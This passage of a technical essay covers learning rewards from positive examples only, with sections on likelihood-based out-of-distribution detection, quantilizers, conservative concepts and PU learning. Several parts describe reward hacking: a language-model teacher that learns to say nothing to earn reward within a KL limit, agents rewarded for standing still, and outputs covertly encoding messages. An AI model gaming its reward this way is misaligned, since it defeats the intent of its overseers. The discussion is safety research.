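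Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed how badly this can go wrong in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*. They trained a generative model called Glow on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and the house numbers 2.389, where a *lower* number means a higher likelihood. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the average gap is about 3,300 bits, a factor of 2³³⁰⁰ in favour of images unlike anything in the training data. Two other kinds of generative model also gave the house numbers a higher likelihood. However, a model trained on house numbers correctly gave them a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images.

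A biased coin shows how this can happen even without error in the model. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. Yet it will almost certainly never occur, because the mixed sequences are so numerous that together they have nearly all the probability.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) applies this kind of reasoning to images, where the failure is most common when the unfamiliar images are simpler than the training images. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, restate the formula behind it. Let P be the distribution of familiar images, Q the distribution of unfamiliar ones, and p the model. The average advantage of familiar images is

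E_P[log p] − E_Q[log p] = KL(Q‖p) − KL(P‖p) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, which measures how varied a distribution is, and KL measures how badly the model fits a distribution. For a perfect model of P, KL(P‖p) is zero. The model fits unfamiliar images poorly, so KL(Q‖p) raises the advantage. But if those images are simple enough, H(Q) − H(P) is negative enough to outweigh it. In the coin example, let Q produce only the all-heads sequence. Its entropy is zero, the entropy of P is 97.1 bits, and KL(Q‖p) is 73.7 bits. The advantage is 73.7 − 97.1 = −23.4 bits, and 2²³·⁴ is the same 11 million. For the robot, a nearly blank image, perhaps from a covered camera, could score higher than an image of a cup on a plate.

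The obvious fix is to reject inputs whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed accepting only inputs whose likelihood is close to the average for the training data. This rejects the 100 heads, and it caught several of the image collections that the earlier models had missed. But the results were mixed in Kim and Yoon's comparison, where one version raised the AUROC for detecting house numbers from 2.6% to 88.7% and lowered the AUROC for detecting photographs of faces from 63.5% to 36.3%, which is worse than guessing.

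### The choice of representation

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that better models won't solve the problem, because density depends partly on how the data are recorded. Suppose good cup placements are spread evenly over a plate with a radius of 10 cm. If the robot records each position as a distance left or right and a distance forward or back, every point on the plate has the same density. If it records the same positions as a distance from the centre and an angle, a cup 9 cm out has nine times the density of a cup 1 cm out, because a thin ring at 9 cm covers more of the plate than an equally thin ring at 1 cm.

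The general rule, for an invertible change of representation f, is

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

where the determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching a region lowers its density and compressing it raises the density. Le Lan and Dinh show that, under weak conditions, some representation makes the density the same everywhere, so that every point looks equally normal. They also show how to build a representation that gives points any ranking one likes. The typicality test fails in the same way. They conclude that the method needs explicit assumptions about what makes something abnormal.

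A good representation can make it much easier to detect out-of-distribution examples. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) computes likelihoods on the features of large pretrained networks instead of on pixels. It reports an average AUROC of 96.35% on a large benchmark, though the method works poorly with features from one common type of network.

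The pretrained features may account for most of the performance. Kim and Yoon add random noise to each image before computing its likelihood, with more noise for images whose pretrained features are less similar to those of the training images. This raises the AUROC on the house-number test from 2.6% to 99.2%. When they discard the image and give the model only the noise, they get 99.4%. Similarity alone, with no generative model, gets 99.5%. The likelihood model adds nothing on this test, and the useful knowledge comes from a network already trained on a huge collection of labelled photographs.

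Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that methods based on feature distance wrongly treat inputs that are far away in feature space as coming from a different distribution, and that larger models and more data do not remove the error. They also find fundamental limits in density models. To address the likelihood problem, *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proposes comparing whole batches of inputs using likelihoods from many parts of a model, because a single overall likelihood discards too much information.

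Detecting unfamiliar images is also not enough for a reward, because an unfamiliar outcome isn't necessarily a bad one. A blue cup on the plate is a success, but it may look less like the owner's photographs than a white cup just beside the plate, which is a failure. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would then rank the failure above the success.

### Turning the scores into rewards

*Random Expert Distillation* (2019) turns a one-class score into a reward for imitating demonstrations. It starts with a neural network whose weights are random and never change, called the target. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce the target's outputs on the states and actions in the demonstrations. The reward for taking action a in state s is

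r(s, a) = exp(−σ‖predictor(s, a) − target(s, a)‖²)

The predictor is trained only on demonstrated behaviour, so its error should be small there and larger elsewhere. With σ = 1, a squared error of 0.01 gives a reward of 0.99, and a squared error of 5 gives 0.007. The reward estimates the support of the demonstrator's behaviour, which is the region where that behaviour has nonzero probability. The reward stays fixed while the policy trains, which avoids the alternating reward and policy updates of adversarial imitation learning.

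The method depends on the predictor failing to generalise. If it matched the target everywhere, every action would earn 1, a degenerate reward much like the one from a collapsed Deep SVDD. But if it generalised too little, good behaviour that differs slightly from the demonstrations would earn almost nothing. *Support-weighted Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) found that the method works well with enough demonstrations but gets worse when they are sparse. *Coupled Distributional Random Expert Distillation for World Model Online Imitation Learning* (2025) adds that the method can struggle when the policy starts far from the demonstrator's behaviour. This is plausible, because an untrained arm earns roughly zero whatever it does, so the reward doesn't show it how to improve. The 2025 method also models the policy's own behaviour, which encourages exploration early in training.

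The likelihood approach has a counterpart in VIPER, the subject of *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Its developers train a model to predict the next frame in videos of experts, then reward the agent according to how likely the model finds each new frame, given the frames before it:

r_t = log p(frame_{t+1} | frames up to t)

The agent learned successfully across 28 tasks, including Atari games, simulated bodies and robot manipulation. One video model could supply rewards for many different tasks. VIPER also outperformed AMP, an adversarial method that produced too narrow a range of behaviour as the expert videos became more varied. These results are surprisingly good given how badly likelihood does on still images. One possible reason is that the model scores each frame by how likely it is given the previous ones, so even a simple image gets little reward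 if it is unlikely to come next.

But the reward is higher for predictable frames, and standing still is predictable. Suppose the experts sometimes wait before reaching for the cup, and the model gives another motionless frame a probability of 0.9. Waiting then earns log 0.9, or about −0.11, per step. Suppose also that placing the cup takes five steps and the experts' movements varied during them, so even perfect imitation gets a probability of 0.5 and earns −0.69 per step. Once the cup is on the plate, each frame has a probability of 0.99 and earns −0.01. Over 20 steps, waiting earns −2.1 and doing the task earns −3.6, so the robot does better by never moving. Over 100 steps, waiting earns −10.5 and doing the task earns −4.4. Longer episodes help in this case, and so would a model that gave motionless frames a lower probability the longer the wait lasted. The VIPER paper warns more generally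 that, with unpredictable training videos, the agent may prefer states that minimise the model's uncertainty.

Waiting can earn even more under Random Expert Distillation, which gives every step a reward between 0 and 1. That reward measures only whether the behaviour is typical of the demonstrations, and if they include pauses, a pause in the right place is as typical as progress. An arm that pauses for 100 steps could then earn nearly 100, while an arm that finishes in 20 steps, ending the episode, earns at most 20 from those steps. The algorithm computes a separate reward for termination, so whether waiting earns more overall depends on the size of that reward.

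### How tight should the boundary be?

All these methods have at least one setting that makes the boundary tighter or looser. For the kernel methods it is mainly the width s, for Random Expert Distillation it is σ, and for a likelihood classifier it is the threshold. When s is very small, the boundary follows each example closely and excludes the blue cup. When s is very large, the boundary becomes a plain sphere, large enough to include a cup beside the plate.

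The owner can estimate the false negative rate by holding back ten photographs and counting how many the classifier rejects. No such test exists for false positives. As Tax and Duin note, choosing the setting that rejects the fewest held-back successes would lead to accepting every possible input.

Their remedy is to invent the failures. They scatter artificial examples evenly through a sphere around the positives, and choose s and ν to minimise

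λ × (estimated share of positives rejected) + (1 − λ) × (share of artificial examples accepted)

The second share estimates how much of the sphere the accepted region fills, so a smaller region again scores better. The owner still has to choose λ, which sets how much each kind of mistake matters.

Artificial examples become very inefficient as the number of dimensions grows. If the positives fill a cube and the artificial examples fill a cube with edges 10% longer, the larger cube has 2.6 times the volume in ten dimensions (1.1¹⁰) and about 13,800 times the volume in 100 dimensions, where almost no artificial example lands near a positive one. Even after Tax and Duin reduced images of handwritten digits from 1,024 pixels to about 30 numbers, they needed 100,000 artificial examples.

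Real failures are not spread evenly either. A random point in the space of images looks like static, and rejecting static, like rejecting random movements, doesn't show how well the boundary excludes near misses. The experiment measures performance only on an assumed set of failures.

Published comparisons can hide this difficulty, because researchers often have labelled failures for testing. Ruff and colleagues chose s for the older kernel method by its performance on a labelled tenth of the test images, which they acknowledge gave it a small supervised advantage. For both that method and the version of Deep SVDD with an explicit radius, they tried two values of ν and reported the better result. The owner of 50 photographs can't do either without labelled failures. A few photographs of cups beside plates would at least allow a comparison between two boundaries, and the 2004 version of SVDD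 can use such negative examples to tighten the sphere.

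## Is it safer to stay close to the examples?

An owner who can't measure false positives can still err on the side of a tight boundary. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested this for very capable AI systems, whose mistakes could be disastrous. The Arbital article *Conservative concept boundary* proposes that the system learn a concept that is simple and counts as few things as possible as positive, and then act only inside it.

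Given the numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19, a conservative learner might choose the concept "primes between 3 and 19", which is narrower than "odd numbers" but simpler than a list of the four. The size principle also favours small concepts, but only because it treats them as more probable, whereas a conservative learner favours them because a false positive may do far more damage than a false negative. It can refuse to handle blue cups without concluding that blue cups are failures.

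### Smiling faces and burritos

An early idea for teaching human values to a machine was to show it smiling faces. The simplest concept that fits those examples might depend on shape alone. A powerful optimiser could then satisfy it best by turning all available matter into microscopic smiley faces, because far more of those would fit than whole people. A conservative concept, which stays closer to the examples, might accept only smiles on people who are experiencing pleasure.

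Conservative planning extends the same preference to how the system reaches its goal, so the system would produce smiles only by means that resemble their usual causes. Arbital admits that this is not a solution. Its own example of a conservative plan is to give people heroin, which it counts as conservative because heroin already exists.

The burrito problem is to get a machine to make a real burrito that is safe to eat. Suppose its developers show it five burritos and five other objects. The machine can tell the two groups apart without a rule against poison. If the developers add a burrito containing botulinum toxin and label it a failure, the machine may learn to avoid botulinum but not ricin. If they add another containing ricin, it may still use radioactive iodine. The developers can never list every poison, but the five good burritos contain none of them, including those nobody has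 thought of. A concept that stays close enough to these five should exclude all the poisons.

A commenter on *Communicating concepts in value learning* doubts that even millions of labelled failures would be enough. The good and bad examples include only things that people or nature can already make, but the machine can make many others, such as a burrito with a tiny self-replicating robot hidden inside. None of the bad burritos contains such a robot, and this one otherwise resembles the good ones, so it looks more like a success than a failure.

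This case is also a problem for the conservative proposal, because a burrito with one microscopic addition is very close to the examples by most measures. The learner needs features that reflect the addition's importance. A commenter in the same discussion questions whether even a superintelligent system would learn to detect danger to humans from a million scans of burritos, and suggests also letting it observe what happens to people who eat them.

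Conservative planning helps here because a machine that buys ingredients and cooks them has little chance to add a robot. If an unusual method seems better in some other way, the machine can ask a person to approve that step.

When one reader asked whether a conservative concept is just a classifier that avoids false positives, the reply was that every classifier is meant to avoid them, so a proposal has to specify how. Penalising false positives more heavily has no effect if the training data contain no failures. *Open-Category Classification* proposes penalising the share of all possible inputs that a classifier accepts, much as Tax and Duin did with artificial examples. But that share is difficult to estimate and depends on how the system represents its inputs.

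### A boundary around causes

Two burritos can look identical in a photograph even when only one is poisonous. Arbital therefore proposes drawing the boundary around the causes of the images, the burritos themselves. For the robot, this boundary would exclude a cup that the gripper holds between the camera and the plate.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) explores how a system might learn such a concept. Its example is a machine that should put a sandwich in a room. The machine learns from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when there is food. A printed picture of a sandwich, a rock of the right weight and a trick played on the person would together produce the same signals as a real sandwich.

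They suggest comparing situations by features that predict future observations. Moving the camera would reveal that the picture is flat, so the fake sandwich should have different features from the real one. This fails if the machine connects its sensors to a simulation, where a fake sandwich can pass every later test. They then consider requiring the features to change slowly. Just before the machine enters the simulation, it could still turn back and see an empty table, so its features should still be those of an empty table, and they could not change to those of a real sandwich in one step. They describe this as a direction for research, and nobody had yet formalised it.

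### The extreme case inside the boundary

Even a tight boundary around the examples may include a few harmful cases, and an optimiser may select them. Suppose a concept accepts a billion arrangements, of which 100 are harmful. A system that picks one at random does harm once in ten million attempts on average. If it instead picks the arrangement that is easiest to produce, and that one is harmful, it does harm every time.

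Taylor and colleagues describe a machine that sees 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects. They want it to make a fairly average screwdriver, but a tiny one might be cheaper and still fit the concept. Training the machine to make objects that a discriminator can't distinguish from the examples may be too strict, for instance if the machine can't get the exact shades of paint. The researchers are also unsure whether "conservative concept" is a natural category or just an intuition about where to draw a boundary.

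Arbital considers a stricter definition, under which a case is exceptional if it is the only one inside the concept with the property the optimiser wants. But anything the machine plans is special in at least one way, because the machine planned it.

### Bits of unnaturalness

Jessica Taylor's formal version avoids the search for an extreme case by having the machine draw its output at random. In *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, a machine studies files that record the position of every atom in some burritos. From these it learns a distribution b, which gives a probability to each possible burrito x. It then makes burritos from a second distribution, f, which may differ from b because its equipment can't make every kind. The bits of unnaturalness of f are

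N = max over x of log₂( f(x) / b(x) )

This is the logarithm of the largest factor by which f makes any burrito more likely than b does. Let c(x) be the cost of burrito x, a number that is never negative. Then

f(x) ≤ 2ᴺ b(x) for every x, by the definition of N

E_f[c] = Σ f(x)c(x) ≤ 2ᴺ Σ b(x)c(x) = 2ᴺ E_b[c]

The expected cost under f is therefore at most 2ᴺ times the expected cost under b. Nobody has to say which burritos are costly.

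Suppose the machine can make only one natural burrito in 1,000, and samples from b restricted to those. Each feasible burrito becomes 1,000 times as likely as before, so N = log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If one natural burrito in ten million is poisonous, at most one in 10,000 of the machine's will be, and the rate is that high only if all the poisonous burritos are feasible. If only one natural burrito in a trillion is feasible, N is about 40 bits, and the bound on the chance of poisoning exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. That is the correct result, because the few feasible burritos could all be poisonous.

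The maximum log-ratio matters because the average can be small even when f makes a rare disaster much more likely. Suppose f copies b 99% of the time, and otherwise makes one particular burrito that has a probability of one in a billion under b. The average log-ratio under f is only about 0.2 bits, but the maximum is about 23 bits.

Sampling at random, rather than picking the most probable burrito, is also important. A commenter on Taylor's post points out that the most probable individual burritos would be small, cold and crystalline, because most of the information in a burrito describes the disorder of its atoms. They are like the 100 heads in a row that were the most likely single sequence from a biased coin.

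Taylor's quantilizers apply the same bound to a system that also aims for a high score. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes a quantilizer as ranking the actions in a base distribution by expected score and choosing at random from the top few per cent. If it chooses from the top 10%, its expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and if it chooses from the top 1%, at most 100 times.

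The robot could generate 1,000 placements of the kind people make, score them with its learned reward, and carry out one of the best ten at random. If one human placement in 10,000 breaks the cup, at most one in 100 of the robot's placements will, however wrong the learned reward is. *When to use quantilization* explains that, for a given limit on how many times more likely the robot can be than people to choose any action, no other strategy achieves a higher expected score. A system that always picks the same action has no such protection, because all the hidden harm might come from that action.

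### Harmless novelty and radioactive burritos

Taylor expects the measure to forbid many harmless things. Suppose machine-made burritos share 40 trivial features, each found independently in half of handmade ones. These add up to 40 bits, the same as if only one natural burrito in a trillion were feasible. A new way of folding the tortilla could therefore stop the machine from acting. Taylor sees no clear solution, since a solution would need a way to decide which departures from the examples are safe.

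Armstrong (2017), in *The radioactive burrito and learning from positive examples*, argues that the measure can also favour dangerous departures. Suppose a burst of cosmic rays had raised carbon-14 levels in food when people made the example burritos, so the machine learns that burritos contain extra carbon-14. By the time it starts cooking, the radiation has faded, so no ordinary burrito qualifies and the unnaturalness is infinite.

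Some of the examples contained bits of tin foil, so b allows for a little metal. With more options, the machine could fill its burritos with tiny machines that remove ordinary carbon, restoring the expected proportion of carbon-14. This lowers the measured unnaturalness, although these burritos are much stranger than the ordinary ones.

Taylor objected in the comments that burritos full of tiny machines would themselves be very unnatural. Armstrong agreed, but replied that b does not rule them out completely. He conceded that a better example might exist.

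The robot provides a better example. Suppose the owner photographed only white cups, and the cupboard now contains only blue ones. If b gives a blue cup on a plate a probability of one in a trillion, the measured unnaturalness of using one is 40 bits. If b gives a freshly painted white cup a probability of one in a million, adding the option of painting reduces the measure to 20 bits, and almost every cup the robot serves will be wet with paint. Extra options can never raise the measured unnaturalness for a machine that samples from b restricted to what is feasible. Armstrong's objection therefore holds even though the burrito example is weak. If the examples share an accidental feature, the measure rewards whatever effort it takes to reproduce that feature.

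### When the learned distribution is wrong

The bound compares the machine with b, which is only its estimate of what people make. Suppose people poison one burrito in ten million, but the machine has seen too few burritos to rule poison out and estimates one in 10,000. With 10 bits of unnaturalness, the bound on the true risk is then about one in ten, compared with about one in 10,000 if the estimate were accurate.

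Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, prove that this gap can be serious. Developers often train language models to earn reward while limiting how far they move, on average, from a model that imitates human text. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator must give some probability to actions that people would never take, especially simple ones. Cohen and colleagues show that a policy can exploit this to earn nearly the maximum reward while staying close to the imitator.

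In their experiment, a language model played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With the looser of two limits, it learned to say nothing, because the student then also said nothing and an empty reply earned half the maximum reward. With the tighter limit of 10 nats, it did this only some of the time. Ten nats roughly corresponds to behaviour that the imitator would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores the student. If they are right, a policy can stay close to the imitator and still behave very differently from the people the imitator learned from.

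Their remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives. It uses the leftover probability to ask for help. If the true model is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely the demonstrator is to take an action, so a policy that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the demonstrator. This would also repair Taylor's bound. The chance of asking for help falls towards zero over time. However, the ideal method needs too much computation to run, and nobody has found a good approximation.

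*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a practical method related to this idea, which combines several existing models and relies only on what enough of them agree on. The algorithm draws an answer from a randomly chosen model. It accepts the answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to it, divided by the average of all their probabilities. After R rejections it abstains. Its risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, which don't have to be identified. If two models out of three each have a risk of one in a million, and R is 100, the risk is at most one in 10,000 even if the third model is malicious. However, safe models may overlap so little that the algorithm usually abstains.

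### More than one burrito

The guarantee from Kalai and colleagues covers one request at a time, and secret information can leak out gradually over many. Taylor's measure has the same weakness. Suppose half of natural burritos contain an odd number of beans, and f produces only those. One such burrito scores one bit, but 100 in a row score 100 bits, because 100 natural burritos would all have odd counts only once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries. Enough burritos would reveal most of f, and f might encode a dangerous message. MIRI notes that quantilizers also do badly in repeated games.

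Taylor suggests measuring the unnaturalness of the process that chooses f. People who make burritos have different habits, so there is a natural distribution over possible versions of f. If the machine's way of choosing f stays within 10 bits of that distribution, every sequence of burritos also stays within 10 bits, however long it is. But the machine would need examples from many burrito-makers to learn how their habits vary.

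Butterfly effects are harder to limit. A single burrito could change the course of history for better or worse, so even natural burritos may have enormous expected harm, balanced by equally large expected benefit. The bound applies only to the harm, and one bit of unnaturalness is enough to remove the half of burritos that would have turned out well.

### Does the learner need to be told?

Christiano (2016), replying to Yudkowsky on Arbital, questioned whether anyone needs to design conservative concepts. Christiano felt hopeless about the case where developers hope that the machine will extend the concept "burrito" to new cases as they intended. In a second case, a burrito is whatever a particular judge would accept, given enough time, and the developers can run that judge. A machine that can learn the concept "definitely a burrito" can then earn a high reward by making only definite burritos,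 so ordinary training already favours caution.

Yudkowsky answered that generalising cautiously from sample burritos seemed much simpler than building such a judge, which would have to detect poisons unknown to its builders and resist tampering. Christiano thought the resources required would be manageable if the judge needed to be only somewhat more capable than the machine. A judge that examines about 1% of the burritos could use 50 times the machine's resources on each one it examines. But the owner of 50 photographs has no such judge to label failures as well as successes.

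## What do unlabeled examples add?

The owner's thousand unsorted snapshots of the kitchen table make it possible to estimate how many failures a classifier accepts, which the 50 photographs alone can't show. If the owner knows that about 300 of the snapshots show successes, and a classifier accepts 400, then at least about 100 of those must be failures, though nobody knows which. PU learning relies on this kind of arithmetic. It needs the class prior η, which is the share of successes in the unlabeled data, and an assumption about how the labelled positives were chosen.

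### Labels given at random

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, formalised the usual assumption, which they call "selected completely at random". Someone goes through a collection and labels some of the positives. Every positive has the same chance c of getting a label, whatever it looks like, and negatives never get one. Let y = 1 mean that example x is positive, and s = 1 that it has a label. Then

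P(s = 1 | x) = P(y = 1 | x) × P(s = 1 | y = 1, x) = c × P(y = 1 | x)

A learner can therefore treat every unlabeled example as a failure and train an ordinary classifier to tell labelled examples from unlabeled ones. It then divides the classifier's output by c.

Suppose the owner labels 60 of the 300 successes at random, so c is 0.2. A hundred of the snapshots are blurred pictures of a cup near the rim of the plate, and 50 of those are successes. About ten of the 50 get labels, so the classifier learns to give a blurred snapshot a probability of 0.1. Dividing by 0.2 gives 0.5, the true share of successes among them. A clear success gets 0.2, which becomes 1. Dividing doesn't change the ranking, so an owner who only wants a yes or no can skip it and lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1.

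The owner may not know c, for instance if the other successes are still unsorted. Elkan and Noto recommend estimating it as the classifier's average output on labelled examples held back from training. In a simulation with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, 20 such examples gave an estimate of 0.1928, close to the true value of 0.2. But the method is exact only if positives never look like negatives. Of the owner's 60 labelled snapshots, 50 are clear and score 0.2, while ten are blurred and score 0.1. The average is 0.183, which implies 327 successes instead of 300. The highest output, 0.2, would be correct here, but a real classifier makes errors, and an estimate based on one example is much noisier than an average.

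### Subtracting the positives

The 50 photographs can also be separate from the snapshots. Positives then make up a share η of the unlabeled data and negatives make up the rest, so any average over the unlabeled data is a weighted average of the two classes. Let R_p, R_n and R_u be the classifier's average loss on positives, negatives and unlabeled examples when the answer "negative" counts as correct every time. Then R_u = ηR_p + (1 − η)R_n, and rearranging gives

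(1 − η)R_n = R_u − ηR_p

The left side needs labelled failures, but the right side needs only positives, unlabeled examples and η. With the simplest loss, 1 for accepting an example and 0 for rejecting it, each R is the share of examples the classifier accepts, so R_n is the false positive rate.

Suppose the classifier accepts 40% of the snapshots and 90% of held-out photographs of successes. If η, the share of snapshots that show success, is 0.3, then accepted successes make up 0.3 × 0.90 = 27% of the snapshots. The other 13% it accepts must be failures. Failures make up 70% of the snapshots, so the false positive rate is 0.13 / 0.70, or about 19%.

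The calculated false positive rate depends heavily on η. It is 34% if η is 0.1 and 7% if η is 0.4. If η is 0.5, the accepted failures come to 0.40 − 0.45 = −0.05, which is impossible. Either η is less than 0.5, the photographs are not typical of the successes in the snapshots, or the samples are too small.

The estimate also weights each kind of failure by how often it occurs in the snapshots. If none of them shows a gripper holding a cup just above the plate, a classifier can accept that arrangement without affecting its estimated false positive rate. This matters a great deal once a policy starts producing its own arrangements, which may not appear in the snapshots.

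### When the estimate goes negative

To train a classifier, the learner adds the loss on positives when "positive" counts as correct, written R_p⁺, and minimises

ηR_p⁺ + R_u − ηR_p

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that for any fixed classifier it is right on average. But training searches for the classifier with the lowest estimate, and a flexible classifier can lower its estimate through the subtracted term without classifying better. With the simplest loss, a perfect classifier accepts every photograph and 30% of the snapshots, and scores 0 + 0.3 − 0.3 = 0. A network that has memorised the 50 photographs and rejects all the snapshots scores 0 + 0 − 0.3 = −0.3. Training therefore prefers this network to the perfect classifier, even though it rejects all 300 successes in the snapshots. If the loss has no upper limit, the score can keep falling indefinitely as the network becomes more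 certain about the photographs.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, point out that the true loss on negatives can't be below zero, so the estimate shouldn't be either. They replace the objective with

ηR_p⁺ + max{0, R_u − ηR_p}

The network that memorised the photographs now scores 0, the same as the perfect classifier. Training could still drift towards memorising, so their algorithm also checks the difference R_u − ηR_p on each small batch of examples. When the difference falls too far below zero, the algorithm takes a step that pushes it back up. The new estimator is slightly too high on average, but for a fixed classifier that makes some errors on negatives, this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

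They tested the idea on distinguishing even from odd handwritten digits, with 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits. For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on the same 100 even digits and 50 labelled odd ones. On new digits, the unbiased estimator did better than the ordinary classifier early in training but worse by the end. The non-negative estimator finished with the lowest loss of the three. But Li, Dai and colleagues, in *Balancing Positive and Negative Classification Error Rates in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, observe that the non-negative estimator's estimated loss on negatives still approaches zero, and they look for a better balance between errors on positives and errors on negatives.

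It may seem surprising that unlabeled digits could be worth more than labelled failures. Kiryo and colleagues cite a result that explains when this happens. For n_p positives, n_u unlabeled examples and n_n negatives, the guaranteed limit on PU learning's error is lower than the limit for ordinary learning if

η/√n_p + 1/√n_u < (1 − η)/√n_n

With 50 photographs, 1,000 snapshots and η = 0.3, the left side is 0.074, and the inequality holds for up to 89 labelled failures. With unlimited snapshots, it would hold for up to 272. The inequality compares worst-case limits, not actual errors, and it assumes that η is known, that the photographs are a random sample of successes and that the classifier is not too flexible. Still, this owner may gain more from a large collection of old snapshots than from spending an afternoon photographing failures.

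More unlabeled examples can't make up for too few positive ones, or vice versa. *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2025) proves that the minimum number of each kind grows as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error, however many examples of the other kind the learner has.

### How many of the snapshots are successes?

All of this requires knowing η, the share of positives among the unlabeled examples, and an informed guess may be well off. Elkan and Noto also worked with 4,906 unlabeled protein records. Background knowledge suggested that about 10% were positive, but they checked by hand and found 348, or 7%.

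The data alone can't settle the matter. Suppose 300 snapshots look like the photographs. Perhaps all 300 are successes. Or perhaps 200 are successes and the other 100 are failures that happen to look exactly like successes. Both explanations predict the same photographs and the same snapshots. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, give the general form. If P is the distribution of positives and N the distribution of negatives, then

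ηP + (1 − η)N = (η − γ)P + (1 − η + γ)N′

for any γ between 0 and η, where N′ is a mixture of N with some of P. In the example γ is 0.1, and one-eighth of N′ consists of lookalikes. The data therefore set an upper limit on η but no lower limit.

The usual solution is to assume irreducibility, which *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) defines as the negative distribution not being a mixture that contains the positive one. The true η is then the largest value that fits the data. *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data* (2016) describes the same choice as preferring the η that makes the two classes as different as possible.

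That is reasonable if every failure is visible in a photograph. But suppose one cup in ten has a hairline crack underneath, whatever its colour and position, and the owner counts a cracked cup as a failure. Then only 270 of the 300 snapshots show real successes. The learner will still settle on 0.30 and accept the cracked cups, and more snapshots won't correct this. The poisoned burritos present the same problem because they look just like the others.

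Under irreducibility alone, an estimate of η may also take arbitrarily long to converge, so practical methods tend to assume something stronger, such as a region that contains positives and practically no negatives. *A Variational Approach for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2019) uses a condition of this kind. Suppose a white cup in the exact centre of the plate is always a success. If 20% of the photographs and 6% of the snapshots show one, then η = 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30. If the chosen region also included snapshots of failures, they would raise the numerator and make the ratio too high.

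Garg and colleagues look for a suitable region by moving the threshold of a classifier trained to tell positives from unlabeled examples. For the owner, the results might be:

| Threshold | Photographs accepted | Snapshots accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 90% | 40% | 0.44 |
| Medium | 60% | 20% | 0.33 |
| Strict | 20% | 6% | 0.30 |
| Very strict | 2% | 0.4% | 0.20 |

The lowest ratio is the best estimate in principle, but the last row is based on only one photograph and four snapshots. Their method therefore adds a margin for sampling error to each ratio before choosing the threshold. If a region contains only positives, the error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

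If even the strictest usable region contains some failures, the estimate of η will be too high and the estimated false positive rate too low. For example, taking η to be 0.33 instead of 0.30 lowers the estimated false positive rate of the loose threshold from 19% to 15%. A robot's own attempts are even harder to use as unlabeled data because η rises as the robot improves, as Xu and Denil (2019) acknowledge in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*.

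### When the labelled positives are a biased selection

People rarely label at random. Suppose half of the 300 successes show white cups and half show blue ones, and the owner labels 30% of the white and 10% of the blue. That makes 60 labels (45 white and 15 blue), so c is still 0.2 on average. But dividing these labelling rates by 0.2 gives a clear white success a probability of 1.5, which is impossible, and a clear blue one 0.5.

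Bekker and colleagues replace the constant c with a propensity score e(x), the probability that a positive with features x gets a label. Each labelled example then counts as 1/e(x) positives. The 45 white cups count as 45 / 0.3 = 150 and the 15 blue cups as 15 / 0.1 = 150, which restores the correct total and balance.

No weight can help if the owner never labels a blue cup, because the learner can't tell whether blue cups are failures or successes that nobody labels. Unlabeled data may even make the mistake worse, since a hundred or more unlabeled snapshots of blue cups will look like good evidence that blue cups are failures.

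The propensity scores are usually unknown, and learning them requires another assumption. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* describes a method that estimates them together with the classifier, assuming that they depend only on certain known features, such as the colour of the cup. *PUe* (2026) warns that such estimates can degenerate to near 1 for labelled examples and near 0 for unlabeled ones, which amounts to assuming that every success already has a label.

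Labeling bias does less harm when people are more likely to label a positive the more obvious it is. A classifier trained on those labels still ranks examples correctly, although its probabilities are wrong. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) reports good results for its method under this kind of bias. However, the bias in that test was mild, since a clear positive was only about 1.8 times as likely to be labeled as a borderline one. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* avoids estimating propensity scores by making a different assumption about how people label.

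The owner could also check for bias before correcting it. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) proposes a test that collects the likely positives, gives some of them artificial labels at random, and checks whether the real labels look different from the artificial ones. The test needs η to decide how many examples to collect, and η is harder to estimate when the labels are biased.

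### Choosing settings without labelled failures

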